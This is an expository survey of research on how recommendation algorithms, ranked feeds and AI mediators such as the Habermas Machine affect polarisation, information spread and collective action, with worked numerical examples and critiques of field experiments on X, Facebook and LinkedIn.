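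*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* describes work by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on how the modeller assumes people influence one another. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, used a very different rule from the one above, in which two people's opinions move closer only if they are already within a certain distance of each other. Making like-minded people meet more often still increased fragmentation, so that result holds under more than one rule.

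Such models can also represent misuse. In the simulations in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, moderately promoting one opinion could quickly make it dominant. The simulations also suggest that filtering contributes more to echo chambers when people's contacts are already clustered.

Some newer simulations are designed to be more realistic. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) built one in which simulated users post and follow one another while a recommendation model retrains on what they do. They set its parameters using data from the social network Mastodon, and its network statistics came within 4–6% of those of another network, Bluesky. They switched the recommendations on either early or late. The chance that two of a person's contacts were also in contact with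 each other differed between the two timings by 10% with 100 users and by 6% with 5,000. But the paper contradicts itself about which timing gave the lower figure, so it supports the claim that timing matters somewhat, but not any advice about when to switch recommendations on.

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) uses a language model instead of a formula to determine how each reader's opinion changes. In its simulations, 100 users wrote posts about remote work. In some runs, recommendation software added 200 links to the network before the discussion began. In others, it showed each post to four users outside the writer's contacts. On a scale from 0 to 1, polarisation was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them.

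Part of this increase arose because people received more messages. The network began with about 250 links, so adding 200 nearly doubled the number of messages they received. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run after the same number of messages, the gap shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. In a separate test, readers simulated by language models moved further towards their own side after seeing an opposing post in 27–40% of cases, depending on the model. If real people do this less often, the simulation exaggerates polarisation.

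### AI that learns from what it helped spread

AI companies train new models partly on text from the internet, which now includes what people wrote after reading the output of older models. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors would die out in this loop and when they would grow. Let E be the average error in people's beliefs and Q the error in what AI systems tell them. In the next period,

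new E = m × E + b × Q

new Q = γ × Q + (1 − γ) × E

Here γ is the weight that retraining gives to older data, and m and b measure how much error people pick up from one another and from AI:

m = (1 − δ) × (1 − μ) × α

b = (1 − δ) × μ × (1 − κ)

People get a share μ of their information from AI, and checking or forgetting removes a share δ of all errors. People and platforms amplify errors by a factor α when passing them on, and a regulator filters out a share κ of AI's errors before anyone sees them.

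Errors die out if m + b is below 1. If E and Q both start at 1, the error in people's beliefs in the next period is m + b. When that is less than 1, the AI systems that retrain on those beliefs improve as well. How heavily companies retrain on recent text affects only how fast errors die out, since γ doesn't appear in the condition. Bos and Bosi compare the tipping point to the one at which an epidemic starts to grow.

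If α is 1.5, δ is 0.2, μ is 0.3 and nothing is filtered, m is 0.84 and b is 0.24. Their sum is 1.08, so errors grow. Filtering out a third of AI's errors lowers b to 0.16, which brings the sum to 1 and stops the growth. Even unfiltered, AI slows the growth of errors in this example. If nobody used it, m would be 1.2 and errors would grow faster. If people got 60% of their information from AI, the sum would be 0.96 and errors would die out without a filter.

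This happens because AI in the model never passes on more error than it contains, while people amplify errors. If errors would shrink in conversations between people, so that α × (1 − δ) is below 1, then adding AI can't make them grow. Bos and Bosi conclude that in exactly this case the required filtering rises with the use of AI. Their formula does rise, but only from one negative number to another, and they treat negative requirements as zero. So the model doesn't support filtering AI in a society whose conversations already correct errors.

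AI could still do harm indirectly. In an extension of the model, people check less when AI is more widely used or less accurate. With α at 1.1 and μ at 0.3, m + b is 0.86 if people remove 20% of errors, but if they remove only 5%, it is 1.02 and errors grow. The danger here comes from people checking less, which is a reason to measure how often they check claims with and without an assistant.

The equations are also an approximation that holds only when beliefs are close to the truth. They can be used to predict when small errors start to grow, but not whether that growth ends in the "informational collapse" that Bos and Bosi warn of, because beliefs would by then be far from the truth. In their model, errors last longer when people mostly talk to others like themselves, although the tipping point stays the same. If a few platforms have most of the influence, filtering at those platforms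 reduces errors more than spreading the same effort evenly.

### How many others people need to see

People may share a funny video without caring who else has shared it, but far fewer would go alone to a protest that the police might break up. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else has, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

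Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 sees one participant and joins, and this continues until everyone has joined. If a feed shows each person only half of the participants, the first person still starts, but half of one is less than one, so nobody else joins. Turnout falls from 100 to 1, although people's preferences haven't changed and everyone still receives the invitation. If chance decides which participants each person sees, the average turnout is 1.6.

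The example is fragile by design, because each person depends on exactly one predecessor. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the protest would fail even if everyone could see everyone else. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited this sensitivity and found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome more predictable. One person who joins on a whim can fill a gap in the sequence.

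A smooth distribution of thresholds is a fairer test. Suppose that in a large town thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that about two thirds of people have a threshold within 20 points of the average. If r is the share of people taking part and v is the share of participants that each person can see, people join when their threshold is below v × r. Starting from an empty square and repeating the calculation until r stops changing gives these turnouts:

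| Average threshold | Turnout when people see every participant | Turnout when people see half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the town | 100% | 89% |
| 30% of the town | 100% | 11% |
| 40% of the town | 3% | 3% |

Hiding half the participants barely reduces turnout in a town that is eager to act, and has no effect in one that wasn't going to act anyway. It stops the protest only in the town in between. Even there, turnout is still 97% when people see 70% of the participants and 96% when they see 67%, but it drops to 21% when they see 66%. The result of the 0-to-99 example therefore doesn't require its neat thresholds, but it holds only for some populations and some amounts of hiding.

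Invented participants can have the opposite effect. In the group of 100 who see only half of the real participants, everybody takes part if each person is also shown 50 invented ones. The town with an average threshold of 40% has a second possible outcome in which nearly everyone takes part, but it can't reach that outcome if nobody is taking part at the start. Fake participants equal to 4% of the town's population would raise turnout only from 3% to 8%, while 5% would set off a chain reaction that brings out almost the whole town.

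This works only if people believe what they see. If they suspect that half the participants are fake and halve the count, a fully visible crowd has the same effect as a half-hidden one. An opponent could therefore help make a protest fail by adding fake supporters and making sure that people find out about them.

### Knowing that others know

In these examples, people react to those who have already acted. But people often have to decide at the same time, so they must predict what others will do. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Michael Chwe (1999) studied how these predictions depend on who communicates with whom.

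Suppose Amina, Ben, Carla and Dev will each protest only if at least two of the others do. All four are willing, but each knows this only about their own contacts. The contacts form a square. Amina and Carla are each in touch with Ben and Dev, but not with each other, and Ben and Dev are not in touch with each other either.

Amina knows that Ben and Dev are willing, and the three of them would be enough. But she doesn't know whether Carla is willing. If Carla were unwilling, Ben and Dev would each know of only one other willing person, Amina, and would stay at home. Amina therefore can't count on either of them, and all four reason in the same way, so nobody goes. If Amina and Carla also knew each other, Amina, Ben and Carla would form a triangle. Each would know that the other two were willing, and that those two knew this about each other, so all three could go.

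In the spread models, triangles are inefficient for spreading news because a message that goes round one returns to people who have already seen it. For the same reason, triangles are good for common knowledge in Chwe's model. Link recommendation based on shared contacts creates triangles, so it may help small groups to act even while it makes the wider network more likely to break up.

Separate personal feeds can therefore prevent coordination without hiding anything, even if s equals 1. A count of how many neighbours have seen Amina's invitation would help if people trusted it. The example assumes that people go only if they are certain that enough others will go, but real people take chances, so a good guess about their neighbours may be enough for many of them.

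### Governments that distort what people learn

A government can also discourage protest by appearing stronger than it is. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models citizens who can overthrow a regime only if enough of them take part. None of them knows exactly how strong the regime is. Each gets a signal of its strength, such as a news report or a rumour, with some random error, and the regime can use propaganda to shift these signals in its favour.

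The citizens know that the regime manipulates information, and they allow for it. But on average they don't allow for it enough, because they can't tell whether a reassuring report reflects real strength or heavy propaganda. Edmond (2007), a draft of the article, proves that propaganda makes the regime more likely to survive if signals are sufficiently precise.

A simplified example shows how more precise information can hurt citizens. Suppose the regime's strength is 40, propaganda makes it look like 60, and each citizen protests if their own signal of that strength is below 50. If signals have a standard deviation of 20, propaganda reduces the share of citizens who protest from 69% to 31%. If the standard deviation is 5, it reduces the share from 98% to 2%. Propaganda raises every signal by 20, which moves almost all of them above 50 when they are precise but leaves some citizens believing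 that the regime is weak when they are noisy. The example keeps the threshold at 50, whereas citizens in Edmond's model adjust it to allow for propaganda.

In Edmond's model, a precise signal has little random error but can still carry the regime's full bias. The result is therefore a reason to worry about AI assistants that give millions of people the same clear answer, if a government has influenced that answer. It doesn't imply that independent journalism helps dictators.

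Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, examine whether the power to distort signals improves a regime's chances of survival. They find that this depends on how much citizens risk by joining an attack. Distortion may achieve nothing when the risk is low. It works when the risk is moderate, and it becomes fully effective as signals become extremely precise. This supports Edmond's result for precise signals but suggests that it may not hold where protest carries little risk.

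### Which assumptions to check

The formula for R assigns every viewer the same probability of sharing, and the fall from 31% to zero depends on that assumption. If a system trained to increase engagement stops showing Amina's notice to 20 of its 60 viewers, it will probably drop the least interested ones. Suppose these 20 each share with a probability of 0.004 and the other 40 with a probability of 0.028, so that the average is still 0.02. Dropping the 20 lowers R only from 1.2 to 1.12, and the chance of a large cascade falls to 21% rather than zero. A censor would instead hide the notice from 20 of the keenest viewers, which would lower R to 0.64.

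Companies could check this in their own records, which show who saw a post and who passed it on. They could also hide a sample of posts from randomly chosen viewers and measure how much less the posts spread. Outsiders can measure only part of this. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from volunteers to estimate how the ranking changed the visibility of accounts the volunteers followed. For people on the far left, the ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 43%. It appeared to lower the visibility of right-leaning accounts by 11%, but this could have been chance. A 22% rise in s would take a post with an R of 0.9 past the tipping point, but would raise an R of 0.5 to only 0.61.

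Models of link recommendation make two doubtful assumptions, that people accept every suggestion and that the modeller has the right rule for how opinions change. A company can easily record whether people accept its suggestions. It is harder to know what would have happened without them, because, as *A general framework to link theory and empirics in opinion formation models* notes, people tend to befriend those who agree with them anyway. Experiments that vary suggestions at random can separate the effect of the suggestions from this tendency. There is less evidence on how opinions change. The review *Consensus or conflict* found more studies of what recommendation systems expose people to than studies showing that opinions became more polarised as a result.

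Thresholds are the hardest to measure. Researchers can't infer them just from the order in which people joined a protest. In Chwe's work, early joiners tended to have low thresholds, but late joiners didn't necessarily have high ones, since some were just badly placed to learn what others were doing. Surveys could ask people in advance how many others they would need to see taking part before they joined, but under a repressive government many would be afraid to answer, and others might not know. A better test would give randomly chosen groups different but truthful information about how many people plan to attend, then count who comes. Repeating this with several different numbers would show how thresholds are distributed, and therefore how much information could be hidden from people before a movement failed.

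## Field experiments on suggested contacts and ranked feeds

### Contact suggestions and new jobs

LinkedIn, a professional networking site, randomly varied the contact suggestions it showed to more than 20 million members in two waves of trials, in 2015 and 2019. Researchers, including LinkedIn employees, later analysed the trials. Members made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs during the trials, but most of these would presumably have come about anyway. Comparing members who received different suggestions gives a better measure of the suggestions' effect.

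For each pair of members, LinkedIn's software predicts whether one would send an invitation, whether the other would accept it, and how much they would interact once connected. It combines these predictions using weights, much as X's ranking score does. One of its most important inputs is the number of contacts the two people share. LinkedIn created versions of the software with different weights and inputs, some of which led members to form more weak ties and others fewer. Weak ties are connections between people who share few contacts or seldom exchange messages. Some versions changed the total number of new connections while others barely did, so the researchers could separate the effect of weaker ties from the effect of more ties.

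Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties are especially useful for finding jobs, because close friends tend to know the same things. Large studies without random assignment have since suggested that strong ties are more useful. But two people with 50 shared contacts probably work in the same field, and they might end up at the same company even if they never connected online. LinkedIn's data showed the same misleading pattern until the researchers used the random assignment in their analysis.

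Suppose that members with one version form an average of 0.2 more weak ties than members with another, and that an extra 4 in every 10,000 change jobs. Dividing 0.0004 by 0.2 gives 0.002, or one job move for every 500 extra weak ties. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if the versions affected people's jobs solely through the connections those people formed. As a check, the researchers confirmed that the versions hardly changed how much members posted, commented or sent messages.

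They counted a job move when a member joined a contact's company at least a year after the contact did, and at least a year after the two had connected. One of their measures of how strong a tie was is

strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of contacts two people share and D₁ and D₂ are the total numbers each of them has. This is roughly the share of their combined contacts that both of them know. If each has 200 contacts and they share ten, it is about 2.6%.

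The chance that a new connection led to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell, so moderately weak ties helped most by this measure. When the researchers measured strength by the number of messages instead, the weakest ties led to the most job moves and the strongest to the fewest. Under both measures, well under 1% of new connections led to a job, even at the most helpful tie strength.

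LinkedIn's members could ignore its suggestions, unlike the simulated people in most models of link recommendation, and those who saw them were slightly younger and more active in looking for work than other members. The results also concern jobs, and a job tip is useful as soon as it reaches one person who wants it. Amina's neighbours, however, need to know about one another before they will act, and contacts who all know each other may work better for that than weak ties. Still, the trials establish that a company can change a few weights in its contact software and so affect what people hear about and where they work more than a year later.

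### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and the algorithmic "For You" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

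Switching it on moved an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If views follow a bell curve, that shift takes someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and affective polarisation did not detectably change.

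Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a clear effect.

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from about 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the feed to 17.1%, while liberal posts rose by only one point. These figures don't show whether anyone at X intended the result. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought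 the company.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, just under 12% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account, compared with about 8% of those who didn't, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. This is the most important finding on who talks to whom, but also one of the weakest statistically. It rests on the 556 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect, so the difference amounts to about ten people. The confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 7.0 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

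Chronological feeds provide some further support for this. They show what followed accounts have posted, so they reveal the effect of new follows separately from the algorithm's choice of posts. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who hadn't. This estimate also comes from a small group, and its interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

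A few follows prompted by an algorithm can change a feed a great deal, even after the user turns the algorithm off. Suppose Ben follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm shows him five activists he would not otherwise have found, who each post ten times a day. If he follows them and then goes back to the chronological feed, he will see 150 posts a day, a third of them from the activists.

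This could explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect that switching it off didn't reverse, or people who choose a chronological feed may just be different. They were older and better educated than other participants, and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would start with new users, switch the algorithm on for a random half, and later switch it off for a random half of those.

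If persistent follows are the right explanation, an off switch is only a partial remedy. It stops the software from choosing posts, but people still follow the accounts they added while the software was choosing. A company could change that only by removing those accounts from people's lists or persuading people to remove them, and many people would reasonably object that they had chosen the accounts themselves.

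### Why Meta's experiments found no political effect

The best-known evidence that feeds have little influence on politics comes from experiments that Meta and independent academics ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), researchers moved consenting users from the usual feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change.

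Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a feed with less content from sources that shared the user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*), and another team reduced the number of reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that neither change affected political attitudes. In a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) interpreted the experiments as showing the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

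Participants in the chronological experiment had used Meta's algorithms before it began, so their lists of friends and pages already reflected years of suggestions. The chronological feed reordered posts from those lists but didn't change who was on them, which may explain why it had no political effect. The X experiment makes this explanation more plausible because switching the algorithm off had no political effect there either. The contrast between Meta's results and X's therefore needn't come from differences between the platforms.

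The persistence of old follows explains the other Meta results less well. Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources, including those they were already connected to. This weakened the influence of old connections, but the experiment still found no effect. Perhaps the reduction was too small or too brief, or perhaps like-minded sources mostly tell people what they already believe.

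Some experiments have paid people to leave Facebook, which cuts them off from both the accounts they follow and the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving in 2020 seemed to lower support for Trump, but the effect fell short of the standard of evidence that experiment's researchers had set in advance. Both results are consistent with followed accounts mattering, although people who leave also lose everything else on Facebook and gain free time.

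The Meta experiments also give a reason not to treat exposure as influence. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large field experiment comparing posts chosen by an algorithm with posts shared by friends. The algorithm's posts were less novel than the friends' posts, but the ones people engaged with were more novel. Suppose 30 of the 100 posts that friends share are novel and Ben opens three of them, while 20 of the 100 posts that the algorithm shows him are novel and he opens five. Counting only the posts he was shown would suggest that the algorithm had narrowed his reading, even though he opened more novel posts.

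### Feeds that favour different content

A chronological feed orders posts by time, regardless of how hostile they are. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to change the amount of hostile content directly. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

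The researchers left every feed alone for three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, and compared each group with its own control group. They measured feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8).

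Both intervals come close to zero, but the opposite signs make the two results more convincing together than either is alone. The similar effect sizes are odd, because the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23% more. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the reduction should have had about four times the effect of the increase. Either a few extra posts in prominent positions cause most of the harm, or the estimates are too imprecise for a meaningful comparison.

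Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a feed can change how people feel about their opponents without most of them being aware of it. But the experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, lasted only a week, and the final survey came the day after it ended. Participants used X on computers and already saw a fair amount of politics there. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

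In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. The 9,386 participants either kept their usual feeds or received one of the five new rankings. Each new ranking went to roughly 1,400 people. In the table below, "toxic" posts are those that software identifies as insulting, threatening or likely to cause outrage.

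| Ranking | What it changed | Affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved toxic items down | 0.042 lower |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal took a typically conservative view | Lower, but possibly by chance |
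| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings | 0.044 lower |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. If polarisation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a new ranking would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person without one 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect.

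The result is also less certain than one would expect from the number of participants. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, although all five were compared with the same control group. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but those who dropped out did not differ detectably from those who stayed.

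Stray and colleagues describe their result as similar to that of Piccardi and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. The 2.1-degree change in the earlier experiment was in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues report that the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees. Part of that fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so their feelings about their opponents changed by less than 1.5 degrees.

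Both teams also express the size of their effects in years of rising polarisation, about three for the first study and two and a half for the second. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't mean that changing a feed would undo whatever happened in American politics in those years.

Participants with a new ranking spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They rated their experience slightly worse. Their news knowledge, well-being and support for political violence did not detectably change. A common objection to better feeds is that people would use them less and companies would lose money. That loss seems small, at least over six months and on computers, but so does the benefit.

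### How well bridging ranking did

Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval is closest to true bridging ranking, because it chose posts that both sides were expected to value. Its effect could have been due to chance, as could that of Uprank Bridging, which favoured posts that sounded constructive without checking who valued them. A ranking with "bridging" in its name had a clear effect only when it also moved toxic posts down. But the differences between the five are too small to establish that any one is better than another. The experiment provides weak support for bridging ranking itself and somewhat better support for showing people fewer toxic posts.

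A miniature social network allows a more controlled test. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, asked about 500 Americans to vote short posts up or down, with 12 posts on each of six topics. They then gave 1,000 other people a feed of three posts on each topic and asked what they believed before and after reading it. They chose the three posts in one of five ways:

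- at random;
- by the total number of votes, up or down;
- by the number of upvotes from the reader's own political side, which is closest to an ordinary personalised feed;
- by how evenly the upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, which was their version of bridging ranking;
- by how many upvotes came from the other side and how many people on the reader's own side had passed over the post without voting, in the hope of showing readers "inconvenient facts".

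Burton and colleagues called the last method intelligence-based ranking. Three of the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and for these the researchers measured whether people's beliefs moved closer together. The other three were predictions, so the researchers could measure whether groups became more accurate. One prediction was whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. It was, so the right answer on their scale was 100. If a group's average belief moved from 60 to 70, its squared error fell from 1,600 to 900.

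The feed based on upvotes from the reader's own side left people more polarised and less accurate than any other feed. People still liked it, and University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that they rated its posts as more insightful. In the first stage, people upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with them and only 24% of those that didn't, so choosing posts by one side's upvotes mostly produces arguments that side already accepts, which may explain why people liked the feed.

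*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes the effects of bridging ranking as highly specific to the topic, with consensus increasing on some topics but not on others. One reason may be that Burton and colleagues defined bridging by how evenly a post's upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives. A post with three upvotes from each side therefore ranks above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives, although far more people on both sides value the second post.

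Each method had only about 200 readers. The researchers drew 10,000 overlapping groups of 100 from them, which shows how much results vary between groups of these readers, but not how another 200 people would respond. The claims about accuracy also depend on just three predictions, and people gave their second answers moments after reading the posts. The experiment is good evidence that ranking can affect beliefs, but it gives little indication of how much a real feed does so over months.

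### When everyone's feed changes

In most of the field experiments, researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept their usual feeds. This allows a fair comparison between individuals, but the results can differ greatly from what would happen if a company changed everyone's feed.

Suppose a new feed directly changes a person's views by d, and everyone's views also move by c × a, where a is the average change among their contacts. If researchers assign the feed at random, people with and without it have similar contacts. Views then change by d + c × a among people with the new feed and by c × a among people without it. The trial's estimate is the difference between the groups, which is d no matter how strongly contacts influence each other.

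If everyone gets the new feed, however, the average change has to satisfy

a = d + c × a

so a = d / (1 − c)

If d is 0.03 standard deviations, the change across the whole society is 0.06 when c is 0.5 and 0.15 when c is 0.8. The trial's measured effect is 0.03 in both cases. Nobody has measured c in these experiments. Stray and colleagues expect it to be positive, because less polarised people tend to like and share posts that are less polarising.

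Trials of sharing features on a very large social network provide direct evidence of this kind of amplification, though for engagement rather than political views. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) reports that effects on engagement often grew as the company gave a feature to more people. One person's sharing brings friends back to the platform, and some of them then share things too.

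Changing the ranking for everyone would also affect what people write. A new ranking for 1,400 scattered people won't lead politicians to change their speeches, but if a ranking that favours compassion reached everyone, politicians and journalists would soon notice which posts did well. They might become more constructive, as Stray and colleagues hope. They might also learn to phrase the same insults in compassionate language, which would make the ranking less effective than it was in the trial.

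Trials can overstate effects too. If a weak tie helps a LinkedIn member get a job, someone else may have missed out on it. Giving every member better-connected contacts wouldn't create as many extra jobs, because the number of vacancies might hardly change. LinkedIn's researchers checked whether the trial had affected other members' behaviour, invitations and suggestions, but those checks don't cover competition for vacancies. Feed trials have a similar problem because people have limited attention, so when one post gains visibility, another often loses it.

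None of these experiments measured whether people acted together, and for collective action the gap between a trial and a full launch could be much larger. In the threshold model, hiding half the participants from everyone cut turnout from 100% to 11% in the town with an average threshold of 30%. Suppose a platform instead hides half the participants from just 1% of residents. Nearly everyone still takes part, so these residents see about half the town participating, which is enough for 84% of them to join. The trial would find a 16-point drop in turnout among these residents, compared with the 89-point drop if the platform hid half the participants from everyone.

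In the more eager town, where the average threshold is 20%, the same trial would show a drop of 7 points, and the drop for the whole town would be 11 points. Compared with the less eager town, the effect is about twice as large in the trial but eight times as large across the whole town. The town-wide effect therefore can't be worked out from the trial result without knowing people's thresholds.

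Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole communities, such as towns or groups of closely linked users, to one feed or the other. Most of a person's contacts then see the same feed, so the comparison includes much of the influence contacts have on one another. The result is less precise, however, because a trial with 100,000 people in 20 towns has only 20 independent units to compare, and a local strike or election in one town could distort the result.

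Outsiders can rarely run such trials on the large platforms, since they can change feeds only for people who install their software. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) recommends open platforms, where researchers can modify feeds and apps while participants keep their existing contacts. Some members of Stray's team are now building ranking software for Bluesky, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Researchers could offer it to some communities and not others, although Bluesky users may respond differently from Facebook's much larger user base.

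### Small averages and power over a society

An average effect doesn't show who changed. An average of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.03, or that 99 people in 100 didn't change and the other moved by three. The second case might matter much more to a political movement, particularly if that person organises meetings. In the X experiment, the change in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably.

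A small shift in opinion can decide a close vote. Suppose a country is evenly split on a referendum, a fifth of its voters use one social network, and the network's feed moves their views toward yes by 0.12 standard deviations. If views follow a bell curve, about 5% of those users switch from no to yes, which raises the national yes vote by about one percentage point. That would change the result if the yes vote had stood at 49.5%, but not if it had stood at 40%. Even this estimate may be too high, because participants in the X experiment changed some of their opinions but not their party loyalties, and they might have voted as they always had.

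Claims that feeds have no power need the same caution. An experiment that finds no effect has tested one change, for weeks or months, on people who had usually used an algorithmic feed for years. Most of the alternative feeds came from researchers who wanted to make politics less hostile. Someone who wanted to keep people from seeing a movement's invitations would change different things and would judge success by attendance rather than survey answers.

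But deliberate steering would take more than choosing an aim and adjusting the algorithm. The effects in these experiments differed between topics and platforms, and nobody predicted that a less hostile feed would make people spend more time on X and less on Facebook. A company would need to run many trials to learn what worked, though it could do so much more easily than anyone outside. The smallest effect a trial can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so, other things being equal, a trial on 20 million people can detect effects about 46 times smaller than one on 9,386.

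## Experiments with AI that writes, argues and mediates

The experiments on feeds changed which posts people saw, but not how the posts were worded. Other mediating systems soften a message before it is sent, suggest a reply, argue a case, or write a statement for a whole group to approve. These systems could help people reach an agreement they would not have found by themselves, but they could also produce sentences that nobody quite meant and that outsiders then take for the group's opinion.

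### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the best-known AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on small groups of British residents, usually five people, who wrote to the software and not to one another. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

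1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements that combine the opinions in different ways. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by members of the same team, mentions 32 drafts as an example.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The software counts these predictions as votes and passes on the drafts that do best.
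4. The members rank the drafts they receive, and the winner of this real vote goes back to everyone.
5. Each member writes a private criticism of the winner. The two models then repeat their work, using the criticisms as well as the original opinions.
6. The members rank the revised statements and choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

If only first choices were counted, two almost identical compromises could split their supporters and lose to a statement that fewer people liked. The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that prevents this.

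The team trained the system to maximise approval. People can approve of a false statement, and the system doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system looks for common ground among participants who are supposed to be informed already, and doesn't inform them itself.

### What changed in the groups

Tessler and colleagues compared the software with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They chose one member of each group at random to mediate, gave that person some training, and promised a generous bonus for winning statements. The groups preferred the software's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs and could not revise their statements after criticism. Their statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words to the software's 126, but the software's advantage in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

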